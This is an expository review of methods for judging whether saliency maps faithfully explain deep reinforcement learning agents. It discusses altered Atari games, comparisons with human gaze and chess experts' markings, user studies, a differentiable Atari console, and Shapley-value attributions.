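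*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) extended HackAtari to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. It compared agents with people on one variation of each of 15 games. Most of these variations were easier than the original games. People's scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. The scores of IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, fell by more than half in 10 games.

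The contrast between agents and people is striking but probably exaggerated. Blüml and colleagues chose variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well as on the original game. People also played the variation after 25 to 30 minutes on the original, so some of their improvement may come from practice.

We can't tell from a lower score what the agent relied on, either. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her child and earns points for punching monkeys on the way. When *HackAtari* removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, PPO agents dropped from 1,838 points to 0. But PPO agents trained on the modified version also scored 0, so the drop may only reflect the loss of an easy source of points.

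Both HackAtari papers measured only behaviour. They argue that saliency maps cannot reveal how an agent uses an object, but they did not measure whether the maps change along with the game. The study with the invisible opponent compared maps with altered games only informally. Beylier and colleagues (2025) later measured both attention and behaviour numerically in two-ball Pong, though their agents trained on the altered versions from the start.

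A larger test could be built with existing tools. A program could average the saliency at each object's position, which OCAtari supplies, then use HackAtari to hide or move the object and record how much the agent's outputs change. Repeating this for many objects and games would show whether changing objects with higher saliency affects the outputs more. The game itself would draw the altered screens, and the test would take much less manual work, though a person would still have to work out what the agent uses each object for.

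## What does agreement with human gaze or expert judgement show?

Each altered game tests only the claims it was designed to test, whereas a recording of where good players look can be compared with any number of saliency maps. But the recording describes the players, so it tests a saliency map only if the agent uses the same information they do.

### Recording where players look

In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) tracked the eyes of four amateur players for a total of 117 hours as they played 20 Atari games they already knew. The tracker measured their gaze 1,000 times per second, with an average error of less than 1% of the screen.

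Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second, and people need 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so players respond to a screen from 15 or more frames earlier. To match gaze and action to the right screen, the researchers paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. If the player held a key down, the game ran at 20 frames per second. Players could therefore look at several objects before a difficult move, and they played far better than people in earlier studies, averaging 440 points in Breakout compared with 32 in an earlier human baseline.

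Long pauses were rare, though. The 7.9 million recorded actions took 117 hours, an average of 53 milliseconds per frame, which is hardly more than the 50 milliseconds of continuous play. The eye usually stays on one spot for longer than that, so the gaze data for a single frame will mostly mark one place.

To turn gaze points into a map, researchers blur each one with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one degree of visual angle. That is about 2 × 3 pixels on an agent's 84 × 84 input. They then compare this map with the agent's, using scores such as these:

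- The correlation coefficient (CC) is the Pearson correlation between the two maps, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 no relation.
- The KL divergence, which SARFA also uses, here measures how badly the agent's map predicts the gaze map. Zhang and colleagues list 6.1 for a random baseline.
- Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the map's average value at the gaze points, in standard deviations above the map's mean.
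- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a pixel the player looked at scores higher than one the player didn't look at, so chance gives 0.5.
- Shuffled AUC takes the second pixel from places where the player looked in other frames. A map that always marks the middle of the screen gets no credit for it.

To see how the first two behave, imagine a Breakout screen made of 100 equal cells, with the player looking only at the ball:

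| What the agent's map marks | CC | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the ball | 1.00 | 0 |
| The ball and the lives display, equally | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| The ball and three other objects, equally | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| Only the lives display | −0.01 | 36 |

The value of 36 depends on the tiny constant, here 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, that keeps the formula from dividing by zero. If an agent uses four objects at once, the correct map gets a CC of only 0.49, because the human player looks at one object at a time.

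### Attention built into the agent

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) scored attention maps using an early release of this dataset, with 44 hours of play. They built an attention module called FLS into the agent's network, so the agent produces a map as it plays, without any changes to the screen. FLS has a Sparse version, which gives coarse maps, and a Dense version, which gives sharp ones. They compared both with two older attention designs, DAQN and RS-PPO, and trained five agents of each design per game. Because the agent's input draws on eight game frames, they pooled the gaze points from all eight.

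The table gives NSS first and shuffled AUC second:

| Game | DAQN | RS-PPO | Sparse FLS | Dense FLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 1.34 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 1.39 / 0.70 |
| Enduro | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.55 | 1.59 / 0.53 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| Pac-Man | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.52 | −0.14 / 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
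| Space Invaders | 1.90 / 0.68 | 1.78 / 0.68 | 1.66 / 0.66 | −0.23 / 0.42 |

Nikulin and colleagues rightly conclude that there is no clear winner. But in their table, Dense FLS is below chance on both scores in Space Invaders, and Sparse FLS is below chance on shuffled AUC in Seaquest, which contradicts their claim that all models do better than random.

How well saliency maps agree with human gaze depends heavily on the score used. In Enduro, Sparse FLS has by far the best NSS but a shuffled AUC close to chance. Its maps probably mark the part of the screen where players usually look, not where they look in a particular frame.

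In Breakout, too, higher agreement with gaze did not correspond to better play. Among these four designs, Sparse FLS scored the most points (624) and had the lowest NSS, while Dense FLS scored the fewest (532) and had the highest NSS.

### Do agents become more like people as they learn?

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), Guo, Zhang and colleagues applied the Noise Sensitivity method to agents without an attention module. They trained 540 agents on six games with the PPO algorithm, varying the random seed and the weight given to later rewards.

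The agents reached screens that no person had played, so Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict human gaze from the screen. On held-out recordings, its maps had an average CC of 0.56 with real gaze. They then took 100 frames per game from a trained agent's play and compared the predicted gaze with the average saliency map of five agents trained from different seeds.

Those five maps were nearly the same, with an average CC of 0.92. This suggests that agents trained the same way use the screen similarly, in which case it would matter less that Huber and colleagues trained only one agent per game. But Noise Sensitivity maps also changed little when they randomised the output layer, so part of the similarity may come from the screen image.

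The average CC with predicted gaze was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after, so more than half of the final agreement was already present before training. This is unsurprising, because even an untrained network's map marks objects, and players look at objects too. The final value is also modest. In the Breakout example above, a map that spread its score equally over nine objects, including the ball, would get 0.32.

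Guo and colleagues also found that agreement with gaze rose along with the game score. Across ten checkpoints during training, the correlation between the two averaged 0.81 in the five games where agents scored (they never scored in the sixth, Montezuma's Revenge). Anything that grows during training will correlate with the score, so a high correlation means little by itself. As a control, the researchers compared the agents' maps with a map of moving pixels. In Breakout, similarity to this motion map tracked the score about as well as similarity to gaze did (0.64 against 0.66). In Frostbite and Seaquest, however, only similarity to gaze tracked the score.

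Better evidence comes from finished agents trained with other algorithms, including DQN. Agents that scored more points also had saliency maps closer to human gaze, with an average correlation of 0.63 over five games. Training time within a single run can't explain this correlation, although there were only three to five agents per algorithm for each game.

They also tried to use gaze to diagnose mistakes. They collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. If the saliency map agreed with gaze less than usual, they attributed the mistake to perception, because the agent had missed something. If it agreed more than usual, they attributed the mistake to the policy, because the agent had apparently seen the danger and still made the wrong move. By this rule, the mistakes in Montezuma's Revenge come from perception, and those in Pac-Man and Seaquest come from the policy.

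There are two reasons to doubt this diagnosis. First, the gaze predictor learned from experts, who rarely get into such trouble, so it had the least training data for these frames. Second, just before a ghost catches Pac-Man, the two are so close that the wide blur covers both, as with the enemies in Amidar, and a person will look at the same small area. Agreement can therefore rise even if the agent ignores the ghost.

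### An agent with a gaze of its own

The dataset is still in use. Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Eyes*, built an agent that has to look around the screen as a person does. It sees one of 25 patches at a time and remembers the last four. It chooses where to look as well as what to do in the game, so its gaze doesn't have to be estimated.

Even so, the comparison with people was difficult. The agent reached different screens from the recorded ones, so Lorenz and colleagues also had to train a gaze predictor. The agent was also much less skilled than the people. In Seaquest it scored 68 points when it could pause, while the best player scored 64,710 in a 15-minute session. Over a whole episode, people looked mostly at the centre of the screen and the agent at the upper left, where the player's figure starts. The two maps became similar only when the researchers cut the human episodes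 to the length of the agent's.

The order of glances still differed. In one scene from Asterix, the player's character is at the top left while the agent looks at an empty area on the middle right. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that saliency maps alone don't adequately measure how an agent samples the screen, because quite different behaviour can produce similar maps. The same caution applies to any perturbation map averaged over many frames before it is compared with gaze.

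### A perfect score without an agent

Agreement does not establish fidelity. If someone presented the gaze predictor's output as the saliency map of a Pac-Man agent, it would match the reference of Guo and colleagues exactly, with a CC of 1 in every frame, even though the predictor never ran the agent. The map would also fail the parameter-randomisation check completely.

A faithful map can also score badly. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents that could play from hint pixels a person would ignore. The Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle are a less artificial case. A person presumably watches the ball, so a map that correctly marked only the opponent's paddle would look like a failure.

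The experiments that varied the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values delayed rewards, probably contain more such cases. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts 35% as much as an immediate one. At 0.9999, it counts 99.9% as much. Guo and colleagues found that maps agreed best with human gaze at 0.9. With higher values, Seaquest agents' maps also marked the oxygen bar, and at 0.9999 the map in their Breakout example mainly marked the number of lives. People can remember what these displays show, so they rarely look at them. An agent without a memory has to read the oxygen bar from every screen, so a map that keeps marking it may be correct.

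Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They call attention that shows in eye movements "overt" and point out that people also keep track of things they aren't looking at. They added the KL divergence because it should penalise a map only for neglecting what people look at. But they scale each map's values to add up to 1, so marking the lives display lowers the values on the ball. In the Breakout example, this raises the divergence from 0 to 0.69, although the map still marks the ball.

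Agreement with gaze depends on both whether the agent uses what people look at and whether the map correctly shows what the agent uses. Guo and colleagues largely assume the maps are correct in order to learn about the agents. Testing the maps would instead require assuming that the agents use what people look at, and the evidence from Pong and Amidar makes this a poor assumption. Beylier and colleagues also measured behaviour because they accept that attention profiles alone cannot establish whether a policy uses the marked features.

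Gaze carries information about how to play well. When Zhang and colleagues gave predicted gaze maps to agents that learned by copying people, the agents' scores rose by 115% on average. That is evidence about good play, but the agent under study may play well for other reasons or may not play well at all.

### What chess experts marked

Chess provides a better human reference, because a strong player can work out which pieces make a move succeed. Gupta and colleagues collected 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move, and asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the pieces important to that move. They counted a piece as important if at least two experts marked it. SARFA, their method for explaining a specific action, reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that an important piece scored higher than an unimportant one about 92% of the time. Its maps agreed with the experts better than those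 of the two older methods, by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues.

The AUC was still 0.92 after the researchers removed a random unmarked piece from each position, which they take as a sign of robustness. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the exact position, but an error that occurs with the piece on the board could occur just as easily without it.

The experts' markings describe the position, not the program that chose the move. The difference may be small for Stockfish, the engine in this test, because it searches ahead and nearly always finds the real reason a move works. A weak program could play the same move just because it usually does so in similar positions, and the markings would then give the wrong explanation for its choice.

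The 0.92 comes from puzzles that Gupta and colleagues also used in choosing SARFA's formula, so it might be slightly lower on new puzzles.

### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

The same researchers then tested whether the maps help people. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, and showed each puzzle either without a map or with a map from one of three methods:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
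| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper says that the maps of Iyer and colleagues are "marginally better" than no map, but its table shows that they are much worse. Players who saw them solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took about 25 seconds longer. The introduction says that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and cuts the time by 31% compared with existing approaches. The table doesn't give these figures either. Compared with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA improves accuracy by 32 percentage points and cuts the time by about 6%.

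Gupta and colleagues report no significance test. If the 600 answers were split equally, SARFA's lead of 16 points over no map would be about 2.9 standard errors. That is fairly solid evidence, although answers from the same player are not independent.

Each SARFA map explained the move Stockfish had chosen, which was also the solution to the puzzle, so the map worked as a hint. A player who used it to find the move learned something about the position, but not necessarily anything about Stockfish. A map that marked only the piece to move and its destination would probably help players solve puzzles even more, without explaining why Stockfish chose the move.

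The two older methods may also have correctly shown what affects the engine's evaluation, rather than what matters for a particular move. In the earlier chess example, a map that marks the white queen can be correct about the evaluation and still distract someone looking for one move. Gupta and colleagues observed that the maps of Greydanus and colleagues often confused players by marking pieces unrelated to the tactic.

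### What viewers understood about an agent

Studies in which people answer questions about the agent itself have found smaller benefits. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people five-second clips of a Pac-Man agent, each followed by three frames of object saliency maps, and asked whether the maps belonged to the clip. In half the trials, the maps came from another clip, in which Pac-Man was in the same area but moved differently. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten.

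So people can connect these maps with what happened in the game, but not reliably. The task is also a poor test of fidelity. An object saliency map shows where the ghosts and pellets are, and people might recognise the clip from that alone, even if every object were the same shade of grey.

In a second task, participants predicted the agent's next move from either screenshots or maps. The maps can evidently change what people expect, since in one example 75% of those with screenshots expected Pac-Man to go left for a cherry, while 60% of those with maps expected it to continue down towards some pellets.

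*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger study of 124 students with no training in AI. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four objects on each map. One group of students saw only the game. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each action, and a fourth saw the game with both the saliency maps and the bars. To draw the saliency maps, the program changed one property of an object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how the expected rewards changed.

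After 14 decisions, the students described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their answers. The group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars did significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Overall, students who saw reward bars did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

Saliency maps and reward bars seemed to help students notice different things. Of the 46 students who mentioned that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. So had all eight who noticed that the agent overestimated the risk of harming its own side. Saliency maps may have helped students notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 who mentioned this had seen maps. But if maps made no difference and half of all students saw them, 10 or more of those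 15 would have seen maps about 15% of the time.

In the tutorial, Anderson and colleagues described saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison is easy to understand but misleading, because an ordinary Atari agent receives all the pixels at once. A student who thinks of the map as gaze may assume that the agent hasn't seen an unmarked object, when the agent may have processed it without any effect on its output.

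### A use for human judgement

Human references still have a practical advantage over insertion scores, because nobody has to show the agent a half-hidden screen, and a gaze recording doesn't favour black patches over blurred ones. Guo and colleagues suggest using disagreement with gaze to find frames worth investigating. That seems a good use, since a follow-up experiment can then show whether the agent or the map is unusual.

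People also have to use the explanation. A map can be completely faithful and still be useless if it marks 20 objects and the viewer can't tell what to conclude from them. You would not discover this by measuring the agent alone. The chess study tested players, and found that two kinds of map left them worse off than no map.

Such a study would test explanations better if it asked people to predict what the agent will do, including when it makes mistakes, because knowing the game well would then not be enough. It would also help to include a group that sees maps from a gaze predictor, presented as the agent's own. If this group predicts the agent's moves as well as the group that sees the real maps, the real maps have helped only by highlighting things that matter in the game.

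## Can a fully known game or an exact definition supply the correct map?

Gaze recordings and expert markings describe people, not the agent. Two approaches are more ambitious and try to obtain the correct map, either by using a system whose workings researchers know completely or by defining importance precisely enough for a program to calculate it.

### An Atari console with gradients

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that researchers can currently test explanations only on unsuitable systems. Decision trees are so simple that an explanation can hardly be wrong, while neural networks are so complex that nobody can check the explanation. The paper proposes using the Atari 2600 itself, originally called the Video Computer System (VCS). It is a real computer with a processor, 128 bytes of working memory and a graphics chip, and engineers know how every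 part works. In 2017, Jonas and Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on nearly the same processor. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised.

Gradient-based methods don't work on an ordinary console because it calculates in whole numbers, so its values change in jumps. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the console in Julia and JAX so that it also provides gradients. They published the result in June 2026 and estimated that the work took about 137 hours, with AI coding agents writing large parts of the code.

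Both versions match the reference emulator on all 64 games they tested, in every byte of working memory and every pixel. The comparison was short, though. After the start-up routine it covered 30 frames for memory and 60 for pixels, or half a second and one second of play, so it could miss errors that appear later in a game. (They do describe a Space Invaders scene 35 seconds after start-up as an exact match.)

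The first trick is to write a memory read as a dot product. Suppose the memory holds 7, 3, 9 and 4, and the program asks for the third cell. Writing the address as 0, 0, 1, 0 gives

0·7 + 0·3 + 1·9 + 0·4 = 9

The formula gives the same result as an ordinary read, but it has a gradient with respect to the memory. That gradient is 0, 0, 1, 0, so raising the third cell by 1 raises the result by 1, and changing the other cells has no effect. Tracing such gradients backwards shows which byte a pixel's colour came from.

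Decisions need a different trick. Take an instruction to jump ahead by 10 if a certain flag is set, where the program otherwise continues at address 100. The differentiable version replaces the jump with a gradual one:

address = 100 + 10g, where g = 1/(1 + e^(−αz))

Here z is 1 if the flag is set and −1 if not, and α controls the sharpness. With the flag set and α = 2, g is 0.88 and the address is 108.8, but the correct address is 110. The straight-through estimator adds the missing 1.2 but treats it as a constant when calculating the gradient. The program therefore continues at exactly 110, while the gradient is still that of the gradual formula, 2.1.

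A tiny change in z doesn't affect the jump, so the jump's true gradient is 0. This is why Maier and colleagues call theirs a "surrogate" gradient. Its size depends on α, a setting that the real console doesn't have. With α = 6, the program still continues at 110, but the gradient falls from 2.1 to 0.15. A map made from these gradients can therefore change even when the game runs identically.

They also ran Space Invaders without the correction, using memory reads that mixed in a little of the neighbouring cells. Rounding removed the errors within a suitable range of settings, but just outside that range a whole column of invaders went missing.

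### The joystick and the cannon

Their demonstration uses Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is 0 at every pixel, which suggests that the joystick has no effect. The gradient can't pass through the cannon's position because that position, like the address in a memory read, can only be a whole number.

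Maier and colleagues restored the gradient with a differentiable sampler, which lets the cannon sit between two columns of pixels. If a white cannon fills columns 10 to 12 of a black screen and moves a tenth of a pixel to the right, column 10 dims to 0.9, column 13 brightens to 0.1, and the other columns stay the same. The gradient is therefore −1 at column 10, +1 at column 13 and 0 everywhere else.

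In the real game, the sampler assigned 100% of the gradient for pushing right to the cannon. The reverse test, which measured how each joystick direction affects the cannon's movement to the right, gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

These maps can be scored because we know what controls what in the game without relying on the maps. We can check this by starting the game twice from the same state, moving the joystick in only one run, and comparing the screens.

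The perfect score was nearly guaranteed, because Maier and colleagues attached the sampler to the cannon's position and the gradient could reach the screen only through that position. They call the demonstration a proof of concept. The zero gradient is more instructive, since it is mathematically correct but misleading about what the joystick does. A perturbation method would avoid this mistake, because a full push of the joystick moves the cannon by whole pixels. It would also work on an ordinary emulator, so the new console mainly adds the ability to test gradient methods.

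They say explicitly that they don't rank attribution methods or study a learned agent. As of early October 2026, no follow-up appears to have done either.

### Knowing the console but not the agent

A complete description of the console doesn't show how an agent uses the screen. It covers how joystick moves produce pictures, but a saliency map is about how the agent chooses moves from those pictures. For example, one Pong agent can follow the ball while another follows the opponent's paddle. Their correct maps are different, even though the console is the same.

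The console could still help researchers interpret an agent's saliency map. They could use the console's gradients to find which bytes of memory produced the marked pixels, and so translate the map into quantities such as the ball's height.

The computer-controlled opponent in Pong is also close to a known agent. It follows a rule stored on the cartridge, and researchers could work out exactly which bytes of memory affect its paddle. The opponent would therefore be a good test for attribution methods, although it reads memory rather than pixels. An agent that learned from the screen would still have an unknown rule.

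### Dividing the credit exactly

The other approach starts from a definition, the Shapley values that Zhou and colleagues also used for planted features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953. To calculate them, you let the players behind a joint result join one at a time, record how much the result changes when each one joins, and average over all possible orders:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)]

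Here v is the result a group of players achieves. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the Shapley value with a parliament in which three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties have a majority, so a party changes the result only if it joins second. Each party joins second in a third of all orders, so each has a value of 1/3, including the one with two seats.

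For an agent, the players are the features of its input, and v is an output of the agent when only some of them are known. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The contributions must add up to the total change. Players who always make the same difference must get the same amount, and a player who never makes a difference must get nothing. If two games are added, each player's contribution to the combined game must be the sum of its contributions to the two games.

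Computing exact values for 16 features requires evaluating 65,536 groups of features, and Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 × 4 Minesweeper board as near the limit of what is feasible. An Atari screen of 7,056 pixels has about 10²¹²⁴ groups, so a program can only estimate the values or work with a few objects instead of pixels.

### Three questions about one road sign

Beechey and colleagues use Shapley values to explain an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions. For behaviour, they divide the probability of an action among the features. For outcomes, they divide the reward that the agent goes on to collect. For predictions, they divide an estimate of that reward, whether or not the features affect what the agent does.

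In their example, a car passes two junctions. The sign at the first points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. The car follows both arrows. Each turn costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, so the car's total is 8 points from the first junction onward and 9 from the second onward. Turning left at the first junction would also lead to the destination, by a route of the same length. Turning right at the second would take the car off the map.

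The two features are direction and distance. Either one is enough to tell the junctions apart, so the values below are the same whether the car knows one feature or both:

| Junction and question | At least one feature known | Neither known | Credit for each feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First: probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| First: reward collected | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First: reward predicted | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
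| Second: probability of turning left | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Second: reward collected | 9 | 4 | +2.5 |
| Second: reward predicted | 9 | 8.5 | +0.25 |

A car that knows neither feature turns each way half the time, because that is its average behaviour over the two junctions. At the first junction, this does not lower its reward. At the second, it gets 9 points half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 4. Someone predicting the reward without seeing the sign would guess the average of 8 and 9. Seeing the first sign lowers this guess because the car is still far away.

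At the first junction, the same sign correctly gets positive credit for the turn, no credit for the reward collected, and negative credit for the prediction.

The difference can be even larger when the predicted result is the same in every position. Beechey and colleagues take a position in noughts and crosses where the agent must block its opponent. If both sides play perfectly from then on, every position leads to a draw, so the predicted result is always 0 and no square gets credit for it. But the opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because an agent that couldn't observe them might fail to block.

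The Atari methods fit roughly into this scheme. SARFA explains behaviour, and the drop in a Q-value explains a prediction. None of the perturbation methods Huber and colleagues compared explains an outcome. To explain one, experimenters would have to make the agent act without part of the screen, continue the game and count the points.

### Should an explanation preserve the reward?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that an explanation should be about the reward, because agents train to collect reward and not to repeat particular actions. For example, steering a car left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid the same collision. An explanation designed to preserve the exact action may then mark features that matter only for the difference between the two values.

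Yang and colleagues train a second network to draw a mask over the screen. The agent acts on the masked screen, and the second network does well if this action earns the same reward as the original one. A penalty on the mask's total brightness keeps the network from showing the whole screen. In most Atari frames the immediate reward is 0 whatever the agent does, so matching it gives the network little guidance, but they also describe a version that compares rewards over several steps.

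They tested how many points Atari agents scored when they saw only what each method's map let through:

| Game | Reward matching | Action matching | Perturbation | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

Matching rewards was hardly better than matching actions here. Both methods did much better than the perturbation method, but unlike it, they train their masks to keep the agent working on a masked screen, which is almost what the test measures.

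In Duckietown, a driving simulator, both kinds of mask marked the white line on the right, but the action-matching mask also marked the yellow line in the middle of the road. When Yang and colleagues removed the yellow line, the agent collected about as much reward as before, while removing the white line sharply reduced its reward. They call the attention to the yellow line redundant and even "fake".

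That goes too far, because their results suggest that the yellow line affects the steering. The agent's actions on masked and unmasked screens agreed less without the line and more when they added two extra yellow lines. They conclude that the line helps the agent locate itself precisely. If so, a map of what the steering depends on should mark the line, just as a map of the turn at the first junction should mark the road sign.

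Yang and colleagues also trained an agent on roads without a yellow line, and the action-matching mask still marked the line. They take this as proof that the method marks irrelevant things, since the agent never learned to use the line. But a network can react to something it never saw in training. Comparing the agent's steering with and without the line would show whether this agent reacts to it.

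In the end they accept that the two principles complement each other. Action matching helps people predict what the agent will do, while reward matching shows what it needs in order to perform as expected.

### What does "missing" mean?

Even after choosing one of these questions, you have to decide what an agent does when a feature is missing, because its network needs a complete input. Beechey and colleagues discuss two general ways to fill in the missing values. The *conditional* way averages over the situations that match the remaining features. The *marginal* way draws the missing values from all situations, regardless of the remaining features.

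Suppose the car's program reads the arrow but not the distance, and at the first junction the arrow is hidden while the 10 miles stays visible. In the conditional version, the hidden arrow must point right, because only the first junction's sign shows 10 miles, so the car turns right with probability 1. The distance is then as informative as the arrow, and each gets a credit of 0.25. In the marginal version, the hidden arrow is equally likely to point left or right, so the car turns right half the time. The arrow then gets a credit of 0.5 and the distance gets 0.

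Both cases use the same agent, junction, question and Shapley formula, but only one of the two maps marks a feature that the program never reads.

Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because the marginal one can combine features into impossible inputs, such as a sign that points left and reads "10 miles", and an agent's response to such inputs may be meaningless. They also note that neural networks tend to use every feature at least a little, so it rarely matters in practice that the marginal version gives unused features exactly zero. That seems a weak reason to prefer the conditional version when the purpose is to find out whether an agent uses a particular object.

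In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost perfectly correlated. If an agent uses only the opponent's paddle, a conditional map splits the credit about equally between the paddle and the ball, whereas a marginal map gives the ball none. Predicting whether the agent will fail when the opponent becomes invisible requires the marginal map.

A black patch is another way to define a missing feature. There is no reason to expect the agent to treat the patch as missing information unless it was trained to, as Beechey and colleagues point out about fixed placeholder values in general.

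### Teaching an agent to play with hidden pieces

In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) trained agents to play Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a 6 × 7 grid and try to get four in a row. (This is Felix Huber, not the Huber of the Atari comparison.) During training, the program hid the colours of randomly chosen pieces. The agent's input still showed which fields were occupied, so it always contained enough information to determine the legal moves.

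In earlier work on photographs, a program searched for the smallest set of pixels that still made a classifier output "bird" when the other pixels were random. The pixels it chose formed the outline of a bird's head that wasn't in the photograph.

Hiding colours during training made the agents weaker. Against a search program that could simulate 1,000 games, an agent trained with all colours visible won 93.6% of games, one trained with up to half the colours hidden won 66.0%, and one trained with up to all of them hidden won 46.9%. Wäldchen and colleagues used the agent trained with up to half hidden for most comparisons. Its maps describe only that agent, and an agent that always saw every colour may play for different reasons.

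Their first test used 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The correct answer was the three pieces that form a row of four with this move. Like the chess experts' markings, this answer comes from the rules of the game, but an agent this confident has probably recognised the row.

Shapley values estimated by sampling did worse than expected. They found the three pieces much less reliably than DeepShap (a fast approximation of Shapley values), plain gradients, guided backpropagation and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. This is probably because the exact formula includes boards on which most colours are hidden. On many of these, even the agent trained for them gave essentially random answers, since no particular move makes sense with so little information. When Wäldchen and colleagues left out boards with more than half the colours hidden, the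 sampled values improved and found at least two of the three pieces in at least 75% of positions.

But leaving out these boards changes the definition, and Beechey and colleagues object that a feature's importance may appear only when enough other features are missing. Suppose an agent goes left whenever it sees at least one of four dots. Each dot then matters only if the other three are hidden. A calculation that never hides more than two dots at once gives every dot a score of 0, while the full Shapley formula gives each a quarter of the credit.

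A second test compared the methods in a tournament. Each method selected the half of the pieces it rated most important to the move the agent would make with full information. The agent then chose a move after seeing only those pieces' colours. Across 1,000 games per pairing, DeepShap, guided backpropagation and a method that searches directly for pieces that preserve the agent's choice did best. Plain gradients were weaker, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did worst. The tournament included none of the perturbation methods from the Atari comparison.

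Guided backpropagation did well in both tests, although it had failed the parameter-randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues. The search method was among the best in the tournament but did worse than the sampled Shapley values at finding the winning row. It often chose pieces that led the agent to the right move for a different reason. If a few other pieces are enough to make the agent play the move, they are a correct answer to "what is sufficient?", even though they aren't the pieces that win the game.

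### One agent, several correct maps

There is no single correct map until someone has fixed the output to explain and the meaning of a missing feature. Even that isn't enough, because features can work together. In the example from the section on methods, the Q-value of going left is 2 as long as at least one of two dots is visible, and 0 otherwise. Compare this agent with one that needs both dots:

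| Agent | Drop when one dot is hidden | Shapley value of each dot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either dot is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both dots are necessary | 2 | 1 |

All four numbers are exact. The drop correctly measures what happens if a single dot disappears, but it is zero for both dots when either one is enough. The Shapley values credit the dots in both cases, but they are the same for two agents that would react differently to losing a dot.

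Four Q-values, one for each combination of visible and hidden dots, fully describe these agents, but a map has room for only two numbers. It has to leave something out, and what it can acceptably omit depends on its purpose. Beechey and colleagues add that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. In their 2023 paper, they accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's x and y coordinates and interpreted the swapped values, which shows how easily people can find an explanation for any numbers.

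Once all these choices are fixed, a correct map exists, and a program can calculate it for a small game. On a board with 16 squares, researchers could run an agent on all 65,536 combinations of visible and hidden squares, then measure how close RISE, LIME or SARFA comes to the exact answer to the question that method is meant to address. Neither the Connect Four study nor the Shapley framework includes such a comparison.
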